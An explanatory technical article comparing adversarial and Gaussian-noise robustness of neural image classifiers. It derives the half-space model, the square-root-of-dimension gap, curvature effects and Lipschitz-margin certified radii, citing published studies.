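# Adversarial Robustness and Noise Robustness in Neural Classifiers: Certified Margin Radius and Isotropic Gaussian Noise

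## What the two kinds of robustness measure

A neural classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that takes an input such as the pixel values of a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Its robustness is the extent to which it still returns the right label when the input is altered. Adversarial robustness measures this for the worst alteration of a given size, the one an opponent would pick, while noise robustness measures how often the classifier stays correct under random alterations. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that accurate image classifiers change their answer after perturbations that a person can hardly see, although random noise does far less harm. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gave an early theoretical account of that discrepancy and showed that, for linear classifiers,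 it grows with the square root of the number of input values.

### One image and one network

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) illustrate both quantities in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Their network sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, into ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. For one test image, they examined how often adding random noise causes a misclassification and how close the nearest misclassified input is to the image.

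The noise test added an independent random number to each of the image's 3,072 values, with a standard deviation of 0.04, or about ten steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The network wrongly labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog". A search for mistakes found a misclassified image only 0.159 away from the original. A typical noisy copy is 2.22 away and is rarely labelled "frog", but a chosen displacement one fourteenth as long produces an error. A displacement of 0.159 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.003, less than one brightness step.

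### The error set and the two definitions

Write the image as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, here $d = 3{,}072$; $d$ is the dimension of the input. The network turns $x$ into a list of class scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each of $K$ classes, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary consists of the inputs on which two classes tie for the top score, so a prediction can change only where a path through input space meets that boundary. A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ that someone or something adds to $x$. Its Euclidean length is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old image and the new one:

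$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}.$$

Ford and colleagues build both kinds of robustness from a single object, the error set $E$, which contains every input on which the classifier gives the wrong label. The distance from $x$ to the nearest error is

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, E) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : x + \delta \in E\},$$

and it is zero if the classifier already gets $x$ wrong. This distance is the adversarial robustness of one image. For the classifier as a whole, let $p$ be the distribution that supplies the natural images. Adversarial robustness at radius $r$ is then the share of images whose nearest error lies farther away than $r$:

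$$\Pr_{x \sim p}\left[\mathrm{dist}(x, E) > r\right].$$

At $r = 0$ this is ordinary accuracy (ties aside), and it cannot rise as $r$ grows. Fawzi and colleagues instead average the distance over all images. An average is easier to quote, but a few very stable images can raise it, and it does not show how many images fail within a given radius.

Noise robustness needs a distribution for the perturbation in place of a radius. With Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ it is the probability that a noisy image avoids the error set:

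$$\Pr_{x \sim p,\ \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[x + \delta \notin E\right].$$

The noise error rate of a single image $x$ is the probability of the opposite event, $x + \delta \in E$, with $x$ held fixed. Ford and colleagues call the property "corruption robustness". Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) call the same idea "statistical robustness" in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it "probabilistic robustness" in *PRBench*, a benchmark that compares 229 trained models on both properties.

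A single wrong point within distance $r$ of the image is enough for the classifier to fail the adversarial criterion, however rare such points are. The noise formula instead measures how much of the noise distribution the error set covers, so an isolated wrong point doesn't affect it, because the noise lands exactly on that point with probability zero. Wang and colleagues point out that a worst-case score ignores how the classifier behaves on all the perturbations that are less bad than the worst one. Two images whose nearest errors are at the same distance get the same adversarial score even if noise almost never fools the network on one of them and regularly does on the other.

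### The length of Gaussian noise

Each coordinate $\delta_i$ of isotropic Gaussian noise is an independent sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability density of the vector $\delta$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|\delta\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. This density depends only on the length of $\delta$, so the noise is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction.

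Its typical length follows from a short calculation. Each squared coordinate has expected value $\sigma^2$, and the squared length is the sum of $d$ of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}\,\delta_i^2 = d\sigma^2, \qquad \text{so typically} \quad \|\delta\| \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this gives $0.1 \times 55.4 = 5.54$. The 2.22 in the opening example comes from the same formula with $\sigma = 0.04$. Ford and colleagues point out that in three dimensions, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of only about 0.17.

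The approximation is tight when $d$ is large. The squared length of $\delta$ has variance $2d\sigma^4$, so the length itself has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, whatever the dimension. At $\sigma = 0.1$ that is 0.07, so nearly every noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies between 5.3 and 5.8 from the original. Noisy copies therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere around the image, and almost none lie well inside it, even though zero is the most likely value for each coordinate of $\delta$.

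Real disturbances need not follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) objects that noise measures assume a perturbation distribution fixed in advance, though engineers rarely know the true one. Wang and colleagues in effect answer that the distribution need not model the world exactly and should reflect the kind of disturbance one cares about. In their experiments, robustness to one distribution carried over well to others. In either case, a noise error rate means little without a stated distribution and noise level $\sigma$.

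### Stable predictions and correct ones

Defining the error set requires a correct label for every altered image, but nobody has labelled the altered images. Ford and colleagues assume that a perturbed copy keeps the label of the original image. This assumption makes sense only for small perturbations, since a large enough one can turn any photograph of a frog into a photograph of a truck.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, showed how much rests on it. Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's prediction and $c(x)$ the true label, and let $x'$ be a perturbed copy of $x$. Researchers had been calling $x'$ an adversarial example under three different conditions:

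- prediction change: $h(x') \neq h(x)$;
- corrupted instance: $h(x') \neq c(x)$;
- error region: $h(x') \neq c(x')$.

If the perturbation preserves the label, then $c(x') = c(x)$, and the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions are equivalent. If the classifier also labels the original correctly, then $h(x) = c(x)$ and all the definitions agree. Papers with different definitions therefore measure the same thing on correctly classified images when the perturbations are small enough to preserve the label.

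Stability and correctness differ on images that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation. A network that labels a cat "dog", and still does so under every perturbation, is stable but always wrong on that image. Fawzi and colleagues measure the distance to a change in prediction, ignoring true labels. They mention the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which no perturbation can change but which is useless. Counting a misclassified image as having distance zero keeps stable errors from being measured as robustness.

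The label-preservation assumption can also fail. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, their network was proven to give the correct original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers then altered digits within that limit to turn them into other digits, such as a 3 into a 5. The network agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than chance. The proof was sound and the network kept its original predictions, but the correct labels had changed.

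That study measured the largest change to any one pixel, but Euclidean length has the same weakness. On larger photographs, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of length 19. Random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch visible, so the assumption that the correct label stays the same is safer for noise than for chosen perturbations of equal length. For CIFAR-10 images and adversarial radii below 1, the assumption looks reasonable, because a perturbation of length 1 can, for example, change one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1, or shift all 3,072 values by about 0.02 each.

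### Bracketing the distance to the nearest error

Anyone can estimate a noise error rate by drawing noisy copies of an input and counting mistakes. Sampling doesn't work as well for finding the distance to the nearest error, because that distance depends on the single worst direction among a vast number. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier findings on ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Verifying robustness for these networks is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the network grows. An exact solver could take a few hours for one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. The paper adds a proof that even a rough approximation is hard in the worst case when perturbations are measured by the sum of absolute changes,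 but it leaves the question open for Euclidean length.

Researchers therefore trap the distance between two numbers that they can compute. An attack is a search for a perturbation that causes an error. If it finds one, call it $\delta_a$, the nearest error can be no farther away than $\|\delta_a\|$. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation shorter than some radius $R(x)$ changes the prediction. For a correctly classified image,

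$$R(x) \;\leq\; \mathrm{dist}(x, E) \;\leq\; \|\delta_a\|.$$

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Ford and colleagues searched near a photograph of a panda for images that their network would label "miniature poodle" and found one at distance 0.189. When they let the search accept any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about one-eighth as far away. The 0.159 in the opening example also came from a search for one particular label, so it is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, which could be much closer.

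Certificates err in the other direction. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, sort them into three families: formal solvers that bound the scores over a whole region; randomized smoothing, which certifies a noise-averaged version of the classifier; and networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, where the certified radius is the margin divided by a fixed multiple of $L$. All three can give a radius far below the true distance. In tests on ten MNIST images, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found certified bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances an attack reached, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. Some of that gap is probably due to the certificates, since Weng and colleagues found that their own certified bounds were two to three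 times smaller than the true distance on networks small enough to solve exactly.

Most of these comparisons use projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. PGD changes the input to raise the network's loss, a number that grows as the score of the correct class drops relative to the others. At each step, it computes how the loss responds to each input value and moves the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the perturbation leaves the allowed ball of radius $r$, PGD moves it back to the surface. It often repeats this a hundred times or more. The loss has many local peaks, so PGD can stop at one of them and miss a nearer or worse error.

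Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. For each batch of images, PGD first looks for the perturbations that hurt the current network most, and the training step then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on those perturbed images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq r} \mathrm{loss}(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

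Because PGD only approximates the inner maximum, the procedure tends to push errors farther away but certifies nothing.

### Who needs which measure

Defending a system against an attacker requires knowing the distance to the nearest error, because an attacker who can choose the perturbation will look for that error even if random noise would rarely produce it. Sensor noise is not chosen to cause errors. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe a network that reads medical scans from hospitals with different equipment. Suppose one network withstands every allowed perturbation on 80% of scans, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%. A second network stays correct under 95% of random perturbations overall, but withstands the worst case on far fewer scans. If imperfect equipment is the only threat, the second network will misdiagnose fewer patients, despite its lower adversarial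 robustness.

European law makes a similar distinction. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults in their environment and, separately, to resist inputs designed to make a model err. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, link the first requirement, which the Act calls robustness, to noise and shifts in the data, and place adversarial robustness mainly under the second, which the Act calls cybersecurity. The Act does not use these terms consistently, though, since recital 27 lists resistance to attack under "technical robustness".

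## Why random noise rarely finds the nearest error

The half-space model is an approximation that treats the decision boundary near the image as flat. It explains most of the gap between random noise and a chosen perturbation in the opening example. We can also use it to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise, or the error rate from the distance.

### The half-space model

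Suppose the classifier labels $x$ correctly and the nearest error lies at distance $r$. Let $u$ be the vector of length 1 that points from $x$ straight at that error. The model assumes that the boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to $u$ and that everything beyond it is an error:

$$E = \{x + \delta : u \cdot \delta \geq r\}, \qquad u \cdot \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i \delta_i.$$

The perturbation $\delta$ moves the input a distance $u \cdot \delta$ in the direction of the boundary. The rest of $\delta$ runs parallel to the boundary and cannot cause an error, however long it is.

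For isotropic Gaussian noise, $u \cdot \delta$ is a sum of independent normal numbers and so is itself normal. Its mean is 0, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(u \cdot \delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i^2 \sigma^2 = \sigma^2,$$

because the squares of the $u_i$ add up to 1. The dimension $d$ has dropped out. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal number falls below $z$. The noise error rate $q$ is then

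$$q = \Pr[u \cdot \delta \geq r] = \Phi(-r/\sigma), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$. A typical noise vector has length 5.54, about 24 times that distance, yet 99% of noisy copies keep the right label. This is because the noise is spread across 3,072 perpendicular directions and moves the image by only about 0.1 along any one of them. A typical noise vector is at an angle of about 89 degrees to the direction of the nearest error.

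The error rate falls very fast as the ratio $r/\sigma$ grows:

| Distance to the boundary | Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Error rate at σ = 0.25 | Error rate at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3 in 10 million | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1.0 | effectively zero | 3 in 100,000 | 2.3% |

If the nearest error to an image is at distance 0.5, a classifier would make no mistakes on a few thousand noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, but dozens at $\sigma = 0.25$. A low error rate at one noise level is therefore possible even when the nearest error is very close compared with the length of a typical noise vector.

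In the opening example, the 0.21% "frog" rate at $\sigma = 0.04$ converts to a distance of 0.115, which is compatible with the upper bound of 0.159 from the search. Ford and colleagues also tested the formula on whole networks.

### A gap that grows with the square root of the dimension

The half-space model also gives the length that a random perturbation needs before it causes an error. Pick a random direction, a vector $v$ of length 1. A step of length $t$ along $v$ covers a distance $t\,(u \cdot v)$ toward the boundary, so it arrives when $t = r/(u \cdot v)$. The squared components of $v$ along any $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, and no direction is favoured, so $(u \cdot v)^2$ averages $1/d$. The typical size of $u \cdot v$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the typical length needed is about

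$$t \approx r\sqrt{d}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is 55.

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues studied linear classifiers under noise drawn uniformly from a sphere around each input. For each input, they took the largest radius at which at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the noisy points changed label. They proved that, for $\varepsilon$ below 1/12, the average of this radius divided by the average distance to the boundary lies between $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{2\ln(2/\varepsilon)}$ and $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{1 - 12\varepsilon}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the ratio is between $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$.

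Their experiment on handwritten digits allows a more precise check of the half-space model. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a single flat boundary, to separate fours from fives. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08, and the average noise radius at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ was 0.97, or 12.1 times as large. The images have 784 pixels, so $\sqrt{d} = 28$, and the model predicts a ratio of $28/2.33 = 12.0$. Two classifiers with curved polynomial boundaries gave ratios of 11.3 and 10.5, slightly below the prediction for a flat boundary.

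### Semi-random noise

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies the cases between a random direction and a free choice of direction. An opponent can combine $m$ random directions in any way, so the available perturbations form a random subspace $S$ of dimension $m$. The opponent looks for the shortest perturbation in $S$ that changes the prediction. With $m = d$ this is an ordinary adversarial perturbation. With $m = 1$ the opponent can only move forwards or backwards along one random line. The paper calls the general case "semi-random" noise, since the opponent chooses the perturbation from a random subspace.

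For a flat boundary, the best direction within $S$ is the projection of $u$ onto $S$, written $P_S u$, which is the part of $u$ that the $m$ directions can reproduce. A step of length $t$ in that direction covers $t\,\|P_S u\|$ toward the boundary. The subspace captures $m$ of the $d$ equal shares of the squared length of $u$, so $\|P_S u\|^2$ is about $m/d$, and the shortest perturbation in $S$ has length

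$$\|\delta_S\| = \frac{r}{\|P_S u\|} \approx r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

The required perturbation length grows only as the square root of $d/m$, so an opponent limited to 1% of the dimensions, $m = 0.01d$, needs a perturbation $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times longer than the unrestricted one. On CIFAR-10, that opponent controls about 31 random directions out of 3,072. If the nearest error is 0.23 away, a perturbation of length 2.3 is enough. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ is more than twice as long but causes an error only once in a hundred draws.

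The theorem for linear classifiers puts bounds around the estimate:

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r \;\leq\; \|\delta_S\| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r.$$

The constants $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and $\eta$ but not on $d$, where $\eta$ sets how often the bounds may fail. At $\eta = 0.05$, both constants lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once $m$ reaches 250, so the estimate is close. At $m = 1$ the bounds are far weaker. For one pair of classes, the proof in *Robustness of classifiers* gives a length between 0.31 and 33 times $r\sqrt{d}$, with probability at least 90%.

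Better mathematics would not remove most of that width, because a single random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary, so even a very long step barely approaches it. With hundreds of directions to combine, this effect averages out.

### Length needed and noise error rate

The $\sqrt{d}$ result and the formula $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ describe the same geometry but measure different things. The first, from Fawzi and colleagues in 2016, is the distance along a random line at which the prediction changes, and it does not depend on $\sigma$. The formula gives the probability of an error at a fixed noise level $\sigma$.

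In high dimensions, nearly every Gaussian noise vector has length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the error rate is about the share of directions in which the boundary is closer than $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In the example with $r = 0.23$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, 1% of directions reach the boundary within 5.54. Along half of all random lines, the image has to move at least 19 to reach the boundary, even going the shorter way. The median distance is a poor guide to rare errors, because two classifiers with the same median can have very different error rates at a low noise level if their boundaries have different shapes.

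### How flat the boundary has to be

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, and a random perturbation puts the flat approximation under particular strain because it travels so far sideways. Suppose the boundary bends like the surface of a ball of radius $R$. After a sideways displacement of length $s$, it has moved toward or away from the image by about $s^2/2R$. A semi-random perturbation has $s^2 \approx r^2 d/m$. The bend is small compared with $r$ only if

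$$\frac{r}{R} \ll \frac{2m}{d}.$$

The 2016 theorem for nonlinear classifiers has a condition of this form. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature $\kappa$ of the boundary between two classes by fitting balls against it. At each boundary point they take the largest ball that touches it there without crossing, on either side, and keep the smaller of the two. The smallest such radius over the whole boundary is $1/\kappa$, and a flat boundary has $\kappa = 0$. The condition is

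$$\kappa\, r \;\leq\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}.$$

When the condition holds for every class whose boundary is close enough to affect the result, the shortest perturbation in the subspace is between $0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}$ and $1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}$ times $r\sqrt{d/m}$. The definition of curvature uses two classes at a time because corners where the regions of three classes meet would otherwise count as infinitely curved, even for a linear classifier.

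For a CIFAR-10 image with $m = 31$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the condition requires the balls to have a radius at least 1,200 times the distance to the boundary. With $m = 1$, the purely random case, the radius must be about 17 million times that distance. The theorem therefore proves the $\sqrt{d}$ gap only for boundaries that are nearly flat. The approximation may still hold for boundaries that bend more, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

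The paper's weak point is its assumption about curvature. In the public reviews from NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, one reviewer asks how anyone would know the curvature for general classifiers. Another objects that the paper takes for granted that the curvature is well defined and small.

### The 2016 tests

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on networks that were standard at the time. They used LeNet, a small early network, on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet photographs. For each network they took 1,000 images and drew a new random subspace for each image. They then measured the shortest perturbation they could find within the subspace and the shortest they could find without restriction. If the prediction is right, the ratio of the first length to the second, divided by $\sqrt{d/m}$, should be 1.

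The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 for subspaces between a quarter and a hundredth of the full dimension. Individual images varied more. For LeNet at the smallest subspaces, the standard deviation was 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and 0.34 on MNIST. Both lengths came from an attack, so each is an upper bound on the true length.

One demonstration restricted the perturbation to combinations of randomly shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These combinations span a space with only 1/228 as many dimensions as the full input space, yet the adversary could still change the classifier's label from "potflower" to "pineapple" without visibly changing the photograph.

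These are strong results for semi-random noise on networks that are now a decade old. They do not cover the purely random case, $m = 1$, since the smallest subspace on CIFAR-10 still had about 31 dimensions. For that case the paper relies on plots of the boundary in two-dimensional slices, each containing the shortest perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries in these slices look almost straight except at corners between classes, but Fawzi and colleagues concede that such slices do not give the $\kappa$ in their theorem. A few random slices would also miss any bending confined to a small number of special directions.

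### Other kinds of noise

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) reintroduced the error rate into the comparison. They increased the noise until the label changed with probability $\varepsilon$, then compared the noise scale with the distance to the decision boundary.

Gaussian noise can have any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each input value varies and which values vary together. Under the half-space model, the noise component along the direction $u$ toward the boundary has variance $u^\top \Sigma u$ instead of $\sigma^2$, so the error rate becomes $\Phi(-r/\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u})$. Noise with no variance along $u$ is harmless, but noise with most of its variance along $u$ can be almost as harmful as a chosen perturbation.

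To compare noises of different shapes, they fix the total variance at 1 before scaling. Their theorem says that, for $\varepsilon$ below 1/3, the scale needed is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}} \quad \text{times a factor between} \quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \sqrt{3\varepsilon}}}.$$

Isotropic noise has covariance $\Sigma = I/d$, so $1/\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u} = \sqrt{d}$, the same gap as before. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the factor lies between 0.33 and 1.10. For a half-space, the exact value is $1/2.33 = 0.43$.

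The paper also covers noise drawn uniformly from an $\ell_p$ ball, the set of perturbations with $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p} \leq 1$. Small $p$ gives sparse noise that changes a few values strongly. The limit $p = \infty$ changes every value independently within a fixed range, as happens roughly when a camera or file format rounds pixel values. Distances now use the same $p$, and the gap is of order

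$$d^{1/p}\,\frac{\|u\|_{p'}}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p'} = 1.$$

If $u$ is a random direction, the gap grows like $\sqrt{d}$ for every $p$ above 1, and like $\sqrt{2d\ln d}$ for $p = 1$. For other directions, it may not grow at all. For example, a classifier that depends on only one pixel value has a gap of 1 at $p = \infty$, because the other 3,071 values are irrelevant and the problem is one-dimensional.

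For neural networks, Franceschi and colleagues replace the curvature condition with a looser one. Within the region the noise reaches, the boundary must stay between two parallel planes, at $1 - \gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$ times the distance $r$. It can be jagged between them, so the condition suits ReLU networks. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces with sharp creases. The bounds then widen by the factors $1 - \gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$, with slightly looser constants for Gaussian noise. The theorem still holds if the boundary stays between the planes for most but not all noise vectors.

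The model's predictions for uniform noise closely matched VGG-19's behaviour on 200 ImageNet photographs. The model also predicted how coarsely one can round an image before VGG-19 changes its label, and most photographs kept their label at 3 bits.

The prediction was less accurate for Gaussian noise restricted to nearly white pixels. The noise scale needed was predicted to be between half and twice $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the boundary, but photographs with many white pixels needed a scale above this range. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the direction $u$ is not random relative to them.

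### Curved boundaries and errors in many directions

For isotropic noise, a more exact version of the half-space formula shows what kind of bending matters. At the nearest boundary point there are $d - 1$ perpendicular directions along the surface. In each, the boundary bends with some principal curvature $\kappa_i$, the inverse of the radius of the circle that fits it best. Count $\kappa_i$ as positive when the boundary bends toward the image and negative when it bends away. Noise with sideways components $\delta_i$ finds the boundary closer by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \kappa_i \delta_i^2$. Averaging over the noise gives

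$$q \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \sum_i \kappa_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

provided the individual curvatures are small.

The correction depends on the sum of the curvatures, so a slight bend in thousands of directions can outweigh a strong bend in a few. With a flat boundary, the image whose nearest error is at distance 0.23 has a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$. If the boundary instead bends toward the image with an average radius of about 300, more than fifty times the length of the noise, the correction is 0.05 and the error rate rises to 3.4%. In the extreme case, where the boundary is a sphere of radius 5.54 centered on the image, about half of all noisy copies would be misclassified, and the half-space formula would put the nearest error at distance zero instead of 5.54.

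*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) studied single perturbations that change the label of most images. It found that most principal curvatures of the decision boundary are close to zero, but that the boundary bends strongly toward the images along a small set of directions shared between them. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, it identified these directions from 100 images and drew random vectors from the subspace they span. These vectors changed the label of nearly 85% of images not used to find the subspace, although they were only one-fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to fool the network on most images.

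Isotropic noise rarely moves an input far along such directions, because only a small part of its length lies in any low-dimensional subspace. Correlated noise concentrated in those directions would therefore do far more damage than an isotropic test suggests.

For years it was unclear how curved the decision boundaries of trained networks are overall, partly because the published formulas for curvature disagreed. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compare these formulas in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* and find errors in them. One formula leaves out a division by the slope of the score difference between the two classes, so multiplying all scores by ten would make the boundary look ten times as curved without moving it. These errors don't affect the 85% figure, which comes from counting changed labels.

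Paiton and colleagues used a corrected formula to measure boundaries near 50 CIFAR-10 test images. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent both toward and away from the image, and it bent much more in subspaces where errors are close than in random ones. For ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative, meaning the boundary bends away from the image. By the corrected formula, noise then causes fewer errors than $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, so using the half-space model to compute the distance to the nearest error from the error rate would overestimate it.

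Their distance measurements point to another failure of the flat-boundary model. For each of 100 images, they searched for the nearest error, then repeated the search in directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to 50 directions in total. A single flat boundary would allow an error in only one of these directions, because every direction perpendicular to $u$ runs parallel to the boundary. Nine rival classes with one flat boundary each would allow errors in nine. They found errors in all 50 directions for every image. For about nine images in ten, the ordinarily trained network had an error within 0.25 even in the tenth direction.

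Errors in many directions make noise more likely to cause a mistake than a single half-space would, while a boundary that bends away from the input makes it less likely. These measurements therefore do not settle whether the half-space formula overstates or understates a given network's error rate. They are also limited to smooth networks, because the curvature cannot be calculated otherwise. Paiton and colleagues replaced the usual ReLU units with a smooth alternative, which had little effect on accuracy. Adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries in the same measurements, so the formula should describe them better than ordinary networks.

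## Certified radius from margin and Lipschitz constant

The half-space model's estimate of the distance to the nearest error can be wrong when the boundary is curved. A certificate must hold for any boundary shape. The simplest kind uses the margin, which is how far the correct class's score leads at the given input, and a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the scores can change as the input moves.

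### The two ingredients

Let $y$ be the correct class of the input $x$. The margin is the score of that class minus the highest score of any other:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

If a network scores a photograph of a frog 4.0 for "frog", 3.0 for "cat" and lower for every other class, the margin is 1.0. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The scores are the network's raw outputs, before softmax turns them into probabilities.

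The vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes $L$ as a bound on the slope of the network. Any number above a valid $L$ is also valid, but the smallest one gives the largest certified radius. For a single differentiable score, the smallest valid constant is the length of the longest gradient anywhere in the input space, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026).

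The inequality applies to the scores, not to the label, which jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite $L$. After ordinary training the smallest valid $L$ is unknown, so in practice one uses an upper bound. The rest of this section takes a valid $L$ as given.

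### The theorem and its proof

If the classifier labels $x$ correctly, no perturbation shorter than

$$R(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

changes its prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this for the margin as a whole. It is slightly simpler to follow one rival class $j$ at a time. Write $\Delta = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ for the change in the scores. Then

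$$
\begin{aligned}
f_y(x+\delta) - f_j(x+\delta) &= f_y(x) - f_j(x) + \Delta_y - \Delta_j \\
&\geq m(x) - \left(|\Delta_y| + |\Delta_j|\right) \\
&\geq m(x) - \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_y^2 + \Delta_j^2} \\
&\geq m(x) - \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\| \\
&\geq m(x) - \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|.
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line splits the new lead over class $j$ into the old lead and the change. The next line holds because the old lead is at least $m(x)$, and the change reduces the lead most when the correct class's score falls and class $j$'s score rises. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the identity $(a+b)^2 = 2(a^2+b^2) - (a-b)^2$, which shows that $a + b$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ for positive numbers. Including the changes in the other scores can only lengthen $\Delta$, and the last line applies the definition of $L$.

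The final expression is positive whenever $\|\delta\| < m(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$. Since $j$ was an arbitrary class other than $y$, class $y$ still has the highest score. Two classes could tie when $\|\delta\|$ equals this bound, so the theorem covers only shorter perturbations.

### Where the √2 comes from, and when another constant applies

Suppose the score vector moves a distance of 1. If only the correct class's score drops, its lead over the rival shrinks by 1. If the movement is split evenly, the correct score drops by 0.71 and the rival's rises by 0.71, so the lead shrinks by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which is the worst case. A cruder proof that assumes both scores can move by the full $L\|\delta\|$ replaces $\sqrt{2}$ with 2 and gives a radius 29% smaller.

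The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is the best possible without more information about the network. For example, a classifier that maps a number $t$ to the two scores $t/\sqrt{2}$ and $-t/\sqrt{2}$ has Lipschitz constant 1. For $t > 0$ its margin is $\sqrt{2}\,t$, so the theorem gives a radius of $t$, which is exactly the distance to the boundary at zero.

The factor disappears if one bounds each difference of scores directly. Let $L_{yj}$ be the Lipschitz constant of the single function $f_y - f_j$. Then

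$$R(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{L_{yj}}.$$

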